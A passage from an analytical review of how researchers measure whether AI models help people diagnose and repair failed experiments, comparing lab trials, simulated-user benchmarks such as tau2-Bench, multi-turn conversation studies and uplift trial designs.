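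Expert review reduces this problem. Singhal mentions the need to separate "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning", and a reviewer can discard a task in which a scientist changed a protocol only because a supply had run out. Some of the recorded decisions are also sound regardless of which laboratory made them. Testing whether a signal causes an effect or merely accompanies it is good practice whatever the laboratory did, so the agents' failure to put it first looks like a real weakness. Still, reviewers who know what the laboratory chose may find that choice more obvious than it was at the time.

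*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from requests that scientists sent to an AI agent, describes giving up a clean answer key to stay close to real work. BenchBench-Protocol makes the same trade-off.

Some newer benchmarks let agents run experiments without a laboratory. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), agents choose which experiments to run in tasks that use measurements from published laboratory work. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) gives them simulated copies of real laboratories, in which most of the results come from real data. The best model averages below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error there is accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. This resembles the error of the LabBench agents that ranked such a test second.

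But a simulation can make the work look easier than it is. An international group of laboratories released a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam two days after BioBasicsBench. The test includes similar tasks in simulation and on real equipment. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 at finding good recipes in simulation and 16.5 when machines mixed and measured them.

### A model that gets its results back

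OpenAI had already tried the more expensive approach, a live experiment. Its *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a common method of cloning, or copying a piece of DNA in bacteria. In this method, a reaction first joins the pieces of DNA, and the bacteria then take up the product. The researchers measured success by counting the resulting bacterial colonies.

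For the joining stage, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds, 44 in all. Scientists carried them out, compared the results with those of the standard method and gave the best data back to the model for the next round. The prompts stayed the same, and people added only answers to clarifying questions. For the second stage, the model proposed 13 variations in a single round, without feedback.

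The best version of the joining stage multiplied the yield by 2.6, and the best version of the second stage multiplied it by 36. Together they produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

Most of the gain therefore came from the stage in which the model received no results. This doesn't show that feedback was useless, because the second stage may have had more room for improvement. But the researchers did not compare the five rounds with 44 variations proposed all at once, a comparison that would have shown how much the model learned from its results. The strongest confirmed version of the joining stage came from the fifth round, as one would expect if the model was learning, though that would happen about one time in five by chance.

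The retests were important because the team had measured each variation only once in the first screening, and picking the highest of many single measurements favours lucky ones. If all 44 variations had worked exactly as well as the standard method and each measurement had a typical random error of 30%, the best would have appeared about two-thirds better. When the team retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. It then confirmed the final improvements in three independent experiments. To check that the new ingredients were responsible for the gain, it removed them from the joining stage, and performance fell.

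A lucky result in an early round can also mislead the model, because the best data go into the next prompt. OpenAI describes one family of variations whose results were so erratic that a single outlier could get it into the next round.

The experiment did not measure uplift, because no group of scientists tried to improve the method without GPT-5 and the people at the bench were already skilled. A side test with a robot suggests how much their skill mattered. The robot carried out an improved version from the first round and got 2.13 times the yield of the standard method, close to the 2.39 times that people achieved, but its colony counts were about a tenth of theirs. Someone with poor manual skills could likewise confirm that a change improves the method and still produce very few colonies.

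OpenAI later connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks (OpenAI, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier published result.

### Improving a method and repairing one

In both of OpenAI's projects, the model's task was to improve a method, which differs from finding out why one has failed. When a method works, researchers can compare its yield with that of every variation and keep the best, without having to understand why it works. Most variations can fail without doing much harm. A failed experiment often yields nothing, and so do most attempted fixes. In the Ginkgo project, the system had something to improve once the first results showed some protein. Jiao, who worked on the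 project, told Scientific American that both sides were somewhat surprised to see any.

The difference is especially large when there are two faults at once. Suppose there are ten things one could change. If two of them would each improve a working method, ten tests are enough to find both. If two of them are broken and either one alone stops the experiment, none of the ten single changes will help, and there are 45 possible pairs to try. People avoid this search by checking intermediate stages, as the thermometer's owner did with a voltmeter. This requires choosing a test for what it will reveal, the skill on which LabBench's agents did worst.

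AI Scientists' Last Exam comes closer to testing repair. Its organisers connected seven models to automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments, mostly with simple liquid mixtures. In most of the recipe tasks, a model had 12 rounds to find a mixture that met a target, such as a particular colour. In some runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong amounts partway through, and nobody told the model.

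DeepTech reports that the fault had a real effect in 20 runs and that the models got back to the target in 12 of them (60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%). Gemini, the best model at finding recipes, failed in all three of its runs. This is weak evidence against Gemini, because if seven models each had three runs and a 60% chance of success in every run, the chance that at least one model would fail all three would be more than a third.

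Records of individual runs show that Claude repeated an old recipe, as a good troubleshooter would, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and reached the target again only in the last round. Kimi also noticed that its results no longer agreed, but it attributed this to instability or noise and never reached the target again.

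## Simulated users who must carry out the repair

The models in AI Scientists' Last Exam could order an experiment and read the result themselves. A model that helps a person must instead ask them to do each check and rely on what they report. Trials can measure how well this works, but they are slow, so researchers often replace the person with a simulated user, a second AI model that plays someone who needs help.

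In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) test whether an AI agent can guide a simulated customer through fixing a faulty phone. Most of them work at Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. In an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk. In the new telecom tasks, the customer also has the phone, and the agent can't operate it.

### One phone with two faults

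In one task, a program switches on the phone's airplane mode and unseats its SIM card. Neither model knows this when the conversation begins.

| | Support agent (the model under test) | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows at the start | The company's troubleshooting guide | The phone shows "No Service"; their own name and number |
| Can look at | The customer's account, line and plan | The phone's status and settings |
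| Can change | The account, for example by enabling roaming | The phone, for example by reseating the SIM card |

In the published transcript, the agent finds the customer's account, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the phone has any signal. The user runs a network check, which shows both faults, airplane mode being on and an invalid SIM card, but reports only airplane mode and the missing signal. The agent asks the user to turn airplane mode off, which doesn't restore the signal. It then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and has the user take it out and put it back, after which the signal returns.

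Like the amplifier with two planted faults, the phone stays broken after the first correct repair, so the agent has to keep troubleshooting. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the phone is connected to the network. The agent gets no credit for naming one of the faults, and any sequence of steps that restores service passes. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining faults in this way and used 114 of them.

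### Guiding someone compared with acting alone

GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. With direct control of the phone, GPT-4.1 completed about 52% and o4-mini about 67%, increases of 18 and 25 percentage points.

The difficulty of giving instructions may not explain the whole difference. An agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, and it saw every reading in full. In the example, it would have learned about the SIM card from its first network check. Some of the loss probably came from information the user left out.

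Agents also had trouble with diagnosis. In another version of the test, the researchers gave the agent the correct steps, so it only had to guide the user through them. Scores rose, especially for o4-mini. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, agents guiding a user almost always failed, while agents working alone did only somewhat better.

These models are now old, and newer ones solve nearly every task in the test. In *Tau2 Telecom*, the score-tracking site LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. If each of the 114 tasks was run four times, as in the original study, 99.3% means about three failures in 456 attempts.

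Those scores are higher than should have been possible with the original simulated user. Annotators read 50 telecom conversations from 2025 and found that the simulated user had made a mistake in eight, and in three of those the mistake prevented the agent from succeeding. At that rate, even a perfect agent would score about 94%. The sample is small, but later testers probably had a more reliable simulated user as well as better agents.

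A score of 99% is good evidence that a model can use a troubleshooting guide to direct a repair when the person carrying it out is cooperative and accurate. But the model is given the guide, and the faults come from a fixed set that the guide covers. A novice whose experiment has failed may have no guide and may face a fault that no guide covers.

### The same task in pieces

Even a cooperative user usually gives information bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects performance by giving 15 models the same tasks both in full and in pieces.

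One task is a maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In one version, the model gets all the facts at once and can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the other, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and each later message adds a fact. If the melt rate comes last, a model that has already answered "three hours" must abandon that answer.

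A simulated user has the whole problem and chooses which piece to reveal next. The researchers also sent all the pieces as a list in one message, to check that the rewording itself did not lower the scores. The table gives the scores for OpenAI's o3.

| Task | Whole | Pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Database queries | 92.0 | 83.3 | 35.4 |
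| Calls to software tools | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Maths problems | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Table captions | 40.2 | 39.4 | 21.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the information came one piece at a time, and 5% lower with the list.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and divided the drop into two parts:

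- aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. o3's score fell from 79 to 68 in a good run and from 58 to 18 in a bad run. The researchers conclude that models become less consistent but keep most of their ability.

That conclusion depends partly on the measures. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. On such a task, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and a model that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a large fall in the chance of success can leave aptitude unchanged. The average score matters more than aptitude or unreliability for a novice who has one conversation with the model before going to the bench.

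Judging from the transcripts, models seem to have done worse because they often proposed a complete answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and held on to the answer when new facts contradicted it. Repeating the facts in the same conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it got the whole problem at once and 59.1 when it got the problem in pieces. A final message restating every piece raised its score to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same pieces were listed in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect what they have said and start a new conversation with it. Someone troubleshooting an experiment can do this too, if they know which observations to include.

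Not every kind of task made the models less accurate. Two of them translated a document about as well a few sentences at a time as they did with the whole document, because each part could stand alone. Troubleshooting is probably more like the snowball problem, since a new reading can overturn the diagnosis. But none of the tasks involved a fault, so the 39% figure shouldn't be applied directly to repairs.

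### Newer models and a dispute about the cause

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because the two figures seem to use different baselines. The 39% compares accuracy when the problem is given in pieces with accuracy when it is given whole. The Decoder describes the new baseline as giving the pieces together in a list, and the original drop on that measure was about 36%.

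The voice model with the best one-shot score may not be the best choice for problems described piece by piece. In *SCB* (2026), a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy when it heard the whole problem at once, 85.0%, but only 55.0% when it heard the pieces separately. GPT-4o Realtime's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. Both models did worse with separate pieces than with a single list of them.

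Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that larger models and better training can't be enough, because people leave out information that no model can recover. This is true of many real conversations, but in Laban's test the model has every fact by the end. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to handle information split across messages as they would handle it in a single message. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so training seems able to address at least this form of the problem.

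Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user never corrects a model's wrong assumption, whereas a real person might say "no, that isn't what I meant" and clear up the misunderstanding. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, since people also misunderstand terms, change direction and give up in frustration. Both effects are plausible, and only a comparison with real people can show which matters more.

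### Putting people in the simulated user's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made that comparison on the older τ-bench. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, with the same AI agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. For each behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty, they calculated:

- similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

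If people expressed uncertainty in 30% of conversations and a simulated user did so in 10%, the similarity score would be 50. An overall index combines these behaviours with the agent's success rate and users' ratings of the agent. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake when real people would have objected. Zhou and colleagues say this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with real people.

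However, the error in success rates was sometimes small. Among tasks of similar difficulty, an agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the user differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. With the newer GPT-5.1 as the user, the difference was 17.2 points. A simulated user can apparently behave very differently from a person and still produce roughly the right score, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users better.

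In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine points, which is as large as many of the differences people use to rank models.

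Training models to play the user may produce better simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small model trained this way that scored 65.7 on a general index of simulation skill, slightly above Claude Opus 5's 64.9. The paper evaluates style separately from how the simulated user reveals information over a conversation and how hard it makes the task for the agent, because a simulated user can get the style right and the other two wrong.

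### Members of the public and medical advice

Bean and colleagues (2025) tested a task that requires diagnosis in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what level of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

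When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without the models. Some novices in Scale Labs' study likewise scored below a model working alone.

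Bean and colleagues then had AI models play the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The models working alone had done so in 94.9%, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop seen with real people. Testing only with simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped.

In the conversations, people often left important symptoms out of their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but people gave one in their final answers only about half as often. So people were often shown a right answer and didn't use it, perhaps because it came with several wrong ones.

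### Clumsy hands, misread instruments and giving up

Researchers can make a simulated user withhold information, as Laban's team did, or report it vaguely. Barres and colleagues wrote one character, a flustered retired librarian, who shares details only when asked. Agents did worse with her than with a calmer office administrator. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, with a user who had no description than with the librarian, so it is hard to attribute the difference to technical skill. How much simulated users leave out or report vaguely depends on the researchers' instructions and may not match what people do.

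Simulated users rarely make mistakes in carrying out a step. In the phone test, the simulated user always reseats the SIM card correctly, whereas a person might put it in the wrong way round and report that they had done as asked. The picture-message faults take an average of six actions to fix. If a person did each action correctly 95% of the time and never noticed a slip, a perfect guide would succeed in only 74% of cases (0.95⁶). At 90% accuracy, it would succeed in 53%. A good agent would catch some of these slips by asking for a retest, but it has little reason to do so in this benchmark.

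The simulated user also reads its instruments without error, because the program returns each reading as text and the instructions forbid making up results. It has a list of everything the phone can do, so an agent that told it to press a nonexistent red button would probably get a question in reply, whereas the volunteers at Los Alamos went looking for the button. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't model the gap between an expert and a novice.

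Giving up is just as hard to study with simulated users. The simulated customer in the example has instructions to express mild frustration after a failed fix and then keep following the agent's guidance. Participants in the eight-week trial, by contrast, could stop working on a task, and some stopped attending.

Programmers could add all of these difficulties. A simulated phone could carry out one instruction in 20 incorrectly, and a simulated user could leave after three failures. But the score would then depend on the numbers the programmers chose. The notebooks and chat logs from laboratory trials could supply realistic numbers, including how often people repeat a mistake. None of the phone, customer-service or medical studies has checked a simulated user against people doing physical work.

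## How the designs compare

Nobody has run all nine tests on the same task, so the table compares their designs rather than their results.

| Case | Who acts | Can anything physical fail? | Does the result return to the model? | Are later attempts recorded? | Comparison | Outcome scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | A model alone | No | No | No | Experts with the internet | All true statements selected, no false ones |
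| Written-plan studies | Mostly people with a model | No | No | No | Mostly people with only the internet | Plan's score on a rubric |
| Novices on computer-based tasks | Novices with several models | No | Only in some coding tasks | Revised answers every 30 minutes | Novices with only the internet | Correct answers |
| Los Alamos pilot | Novices with ChatGPT | Yes | If the novice reports it | Yes, one repeat | Novices with only the internet | Stages finished, protein detected |
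| Eight-week trial | Novices with several models | Yes | If the novice reports it | Yes, without limit | Novices with only the internet | Samples that pass, steps, time, attempts |
| Transcript reanalysis | The trial's AI group | Yes | If the novice reports it | Last attempt only | None without AI | Workable materials and method |
| Project Fetch | A team with Claude, later Claude alone | Yes | Yes | Described but not counted | A team with only the internet | Tasks completed, time |
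| Laboratory-record benchmarks | A model alone | No, the experiment is over | No | No | Other models | Match with a rubric |
| Phone repair with a simulated user | A model instructing a second model | No, the phone is simulated | If the simulated user reports it | Within one conversation | The same model operating the phone | Whether the phone works |

Only the two laboratory studies and Anthropic's Project Fetch gave people something physical that could fail. None of the three scored whether people had found the cause of a failure before they fixed it. Question tests and laboratory-record benchmarks often score a diagnosis, but nobody then attempts the repair. The transcript reanalysis, which uses the eight-week trial's data, comes closest to covering both diagnosis and repair, because it checked whether each person's last attempt could have worked and whether they completed the task.

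### Getting started and getting it working

Final success matters most to the person doing the work, but people can succeed without any troubleshooting. In the Los Alamos pilot, four of the seven people who finished did so on their first attempt, so they had no failed result to explain.

Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, but it mixes troubleshooting with getting started. In the eight-week trial, 10 of the 22 steps required only reporting that work had begun or requesting materials.

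The trial's milestones required a partly successful result. For three of the tasks, Hong and colleagues give enough figures to separate progress up to the milestone from progress after it.

| Task | Reached milestone, AI (of 77) | Reached milestone, internet (of 76) | Then finished, AI | Then finished, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 49 | 53 (91%) | 42 (86%) |
| Second core task | 22 | 18 | 12 (55%) | 14 (78%) |
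| Fifth task | 14 | 7 | 8 (57%) | 5 (71%) |

(The third core task is missing because people could pass it without reaching its milestone.)

After the milestone, the AI group did slightly better in cell culture and worse in the other two. The numbers are small, and the people who reached a milestone with AI may differ from those who reached it without AI, so these results don't establish that AI helped novices to begin and then hindered them.

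Measuring time to success can reveal help that counting final successes misses. By the trial's estimates, half of the internet group had succeeded at cell culture after 45 days and half of the AI group after 31. The groups' progress over time differed significantly (P = 0.012 on a one-sided test), although their final success rates did not. As with the number of attempts, the difference may not reflect better troubleshooting, since a group can also finish earlier because it started earlier.

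### Who is left to recover

Recovery can be a misleading measure of troubleshooting, though it sounds like the best one, because AI can change who fails. The people with a failure to recover from may therefore differ between the groups, as in the Los Alamos pilot.

Suppose each group in a trial has 50 fast learners and 50 slow learners. On a second attempt, 60% of the fast learners and 20% of the slow learners succeed, with or without AI. AI's only effect is to raise the number of fast learners who succeed on their first attempt from 10 to 40.

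| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed on the first attempt | 10 | 40 |
| Fail on the first attempt | 40 fast, 50 slow | 10 fast, 50 slow |
| Recover on the second attempt | 24 fast, 10 slow | 6 fast, 10 slow |
| Recovery rate | 34 of 90 (38%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Succeed within two attempts | 44 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The recovery rate is 11 points lower with AI, even though AI makes nobody worse at recovering and more people succeed overall. Thirty fast learners account for the whole difference. Without AI, they fail at first and 60% of them recover, but with AI they succeed the first time and so don't count towards the recovery rate. The other 60 people fail at first with or without AI, and 27% of them recover either way. Researchers can't compare just those 60, because they never see how a participant would have done in the other group.

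The error can also make the AI group's recovery rate look too high. This would happen if AI mainly helped slow learners succeed on their first attempt, because fast learners would then make up more of the group's failures.

The same problem affects the milestone figures. AI may have brought some people to the milestone who would otherwise have got stuck earlier, and these people may have been less likely to finish. The gap between 55% and 78% in the second core task is therefore weak evidence that AI did harm after the milestone. The incorrect advice in the transcripts for that task is better evidence of a problem.

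Counting everyone in each group avoids this problem. In the example, comparing 44 with 56 successes within two attempts is fair, but it doesn't show whether AI improved the first attempt or the second. A planted fault could separate these effects, but none of the nine cases combined a planted physical fault with a comparison between people with and without AI. None randomly assigned access to AI after people had failed, which would also have made the groups comparable.

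### Whether more conversation helps

The UK AI Security Institute found that people who used the model more succeeded more often. The eight-week trial tested for such a link only in cell culture and found no significant one. Neither result shows whether the same person would have done better by using the model more.

One reason is that success can make a conversation longer. Suppose people ask the AI ten questions at each stage of a task. Someone who completes five stages asks 50 questions, while someone who gives up during the first stage asks ten. AI use would then rise with success even if none of the answers helped.

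Harder problems can also make conversations longer, which would hide a benefit of using AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise, even within the same kind of task. If novices behave the same way, the people with the hardest problems will be among the heaviest users.

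A third possibility is that diligent people use every resource more and succeed more often. In the trial, participants whose number of YouTube searches was one standard deviation higher had 1.45 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% interval 0.96 to 2.18), close to the 1.39 for AI use. Neither figure is statistically significant, and even a precise estimate could reflect effort rather than what people learned from the videos or the models.

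The trial usefully measured average use per session, so people did not count as heavy users merely because they attended for longer. The Institute has published only two sentences about its finding, and they don't give the number of participants, the size of the difference or how it measured interaction. The Institute says it aims to release more of this work.

Unpublished studies are common in this field. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers running them. Nine had been published and four were under review, but those researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns.

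Scale Labs' half-hourly checkpoints provide somewhat better evidence for work at a computer, because scores rose over time mainly for novices with AI. But the comparison is between several hours of AI access and none, not between more and less conversation with the AI.

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies give participants stronger and more frequent training in using models. By giving the extra training to a random half of the AI group, researchers could test more directly whether it changes how people use the models and how often they succeed. They still couldn't tell whether the number of messages mattered or their quality.

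### Cost and timing

Righetti, writing for METR, calls the costs of large laboratory trials and question tests comparable. The eight-week trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

How the cost of a benchmark compares with that of a trial depends partly on how often people reuse the benchmark. If developers run a $0.4 million benchmark on 20 models, it costs $20,000 per model to create, plus the small cost of each run. A trial's results apply directly only to the models its participants used. Righetti responds that models now overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. A company can use a benchmark to help rule out a risk only while models score below experts, so the benchmark's cost per useful year is closer to a trial's.

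The trial cost an average of about $12,400 per participant. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another participant should cost less than that. He also says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true of the practical arrangements, but a separate group for each model would require either more participants or smaller groups, and smaller groups would give less precise results.

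Timing is harder to fix. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, and Righetti counts four frontier models that launched while the trial was running. The AI group got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so the result is for a changing mixture of models. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that one solution is to use a fixed version of the model throughout a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model is older by the time the study ends.

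Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months, but the published results would still lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the 2025 trial ended on 22 August. With the same delay, the newest published trial would always be between six and twelve months old. For periods when evidence is needed constantly, Righetti suggests that researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as models appear.

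Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards around it, but not around copies people have already downloaded. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because the work can take months.

Righetti would use trials to check existing benchmarks, while Romero-Severson and colleagues would also use trials to create new benchmarks. The plans are compatible but need different amounts of evidence.

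Researchers need several trials to check whether uplift rises with scores on an existing benchmark, and each trial has a wide margin of error. If the share of novices who succeed with AI rose from 5% to 15% between two trials, each with 77 people in its AI group, researchers would have at best an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At two trials a year, they might need several years to learn whether the benchmark tracks uplift.

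The Los Alamos plan could begin with a single large trial, since even one case of a model misleading a novice can become a test question. But these questions may become outdated quickly. Changing the model seemed to solve the red-button problem, and 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes in the 2025 transcripts. A benchmark built only from old mistakes could become too easy and miss the ways newer models mislead people, so it would need new trials too, though perhaps fewer of them.

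### Comparing a newer model with an older one

Researchers who study software developers are finding it harder to recruit people who will work without AI. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025, and began a larger study that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

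This probably makes the measured benefit too small, because the people who refuse may be those AI helps most. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 10% of their time and the other half 50%, for an average of 30%. If four-fifths of the second half refuse to take part, the average among the remaining developers is only 17%. Becker and colleagues also think cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part. They could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once.

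METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned every participant an AI model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

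Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so it should attract people who would refuse an ordinary trial. The fixed task makes results easier to compare. A script's running time also provides more information than a pass or fail, because it can improve by any amount and researchers can follow it throughout the day. The main result of the eight-week trial, by contrast, depended on nine successes. Comparing two models also fits the decision a company faces about whether to release a newer model when people already have the older one.

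The design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast at this task as they would be alone, a further 1.8-fold gain makes them 5.4 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 makes no difference, they are only 1.8 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could also hide a large cumulative increase (the "boiling frog" problem).

The size of the speed-up also depends on which performance target researchers choose. If the Opus 4.6 group made nearly all its progress in the first five hours, a slightly better result from the other group could look like a large saving of time. Readers can't tell from a single figure whether this happened or one group had a steady advantage throughout the day. The task also differs from repairing something broken, because the script already runs and participants only have to make it faster.

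Comparing two models in a laboratory trial would be harder if the outcome were still success or failure. The trial would need nearly 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%. Measuring the quality of a sample instead could reduce that number, but only if most participants had a sample to measure.

Laboratory researchers can still recruit comparison groups that work without AI, at least among novices. At the end of the eight-week trial, 65 people in the internet group said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four occasional users did not change any of the conclusions. Experienced scientists may be less willing to work without AI. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly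 half of the scientists surveyed said they used some form of AI every day.

### What scientists report from the bench

The same survey suggests that AI has helped less with physical experiments than with the work around them. Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI.

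These answers cover real projects, but they don't measure uplift because nobody compared similar scientists with and without AI. People may also misjudge how much time they save. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the results, although a finding that AI leaves a bottleneck in place does little to promote them.

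Laboratory work can become the bottleneck even if AI speeds it up. If planning a project falls from ten weeks to four and the experiments fall from eight weeks to seven, the experiments become the longest stage. The survey is therefore consistent with AI helping less in the laboratory than in planning, rather than not helping there at all.

Checking the AI's work takes up part of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Some answers take far longer to check than others. Software can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

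Scientists also seem to use chatbots mostly for other work. Liao and colleagues, all three of whom work for OpenAI and one also for Duke University, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. For most bench work, a person still has to try the model's suggestion and describe what happened. Automated laboratories might eventually let models test more of their own suggestions, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can still automate only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive.
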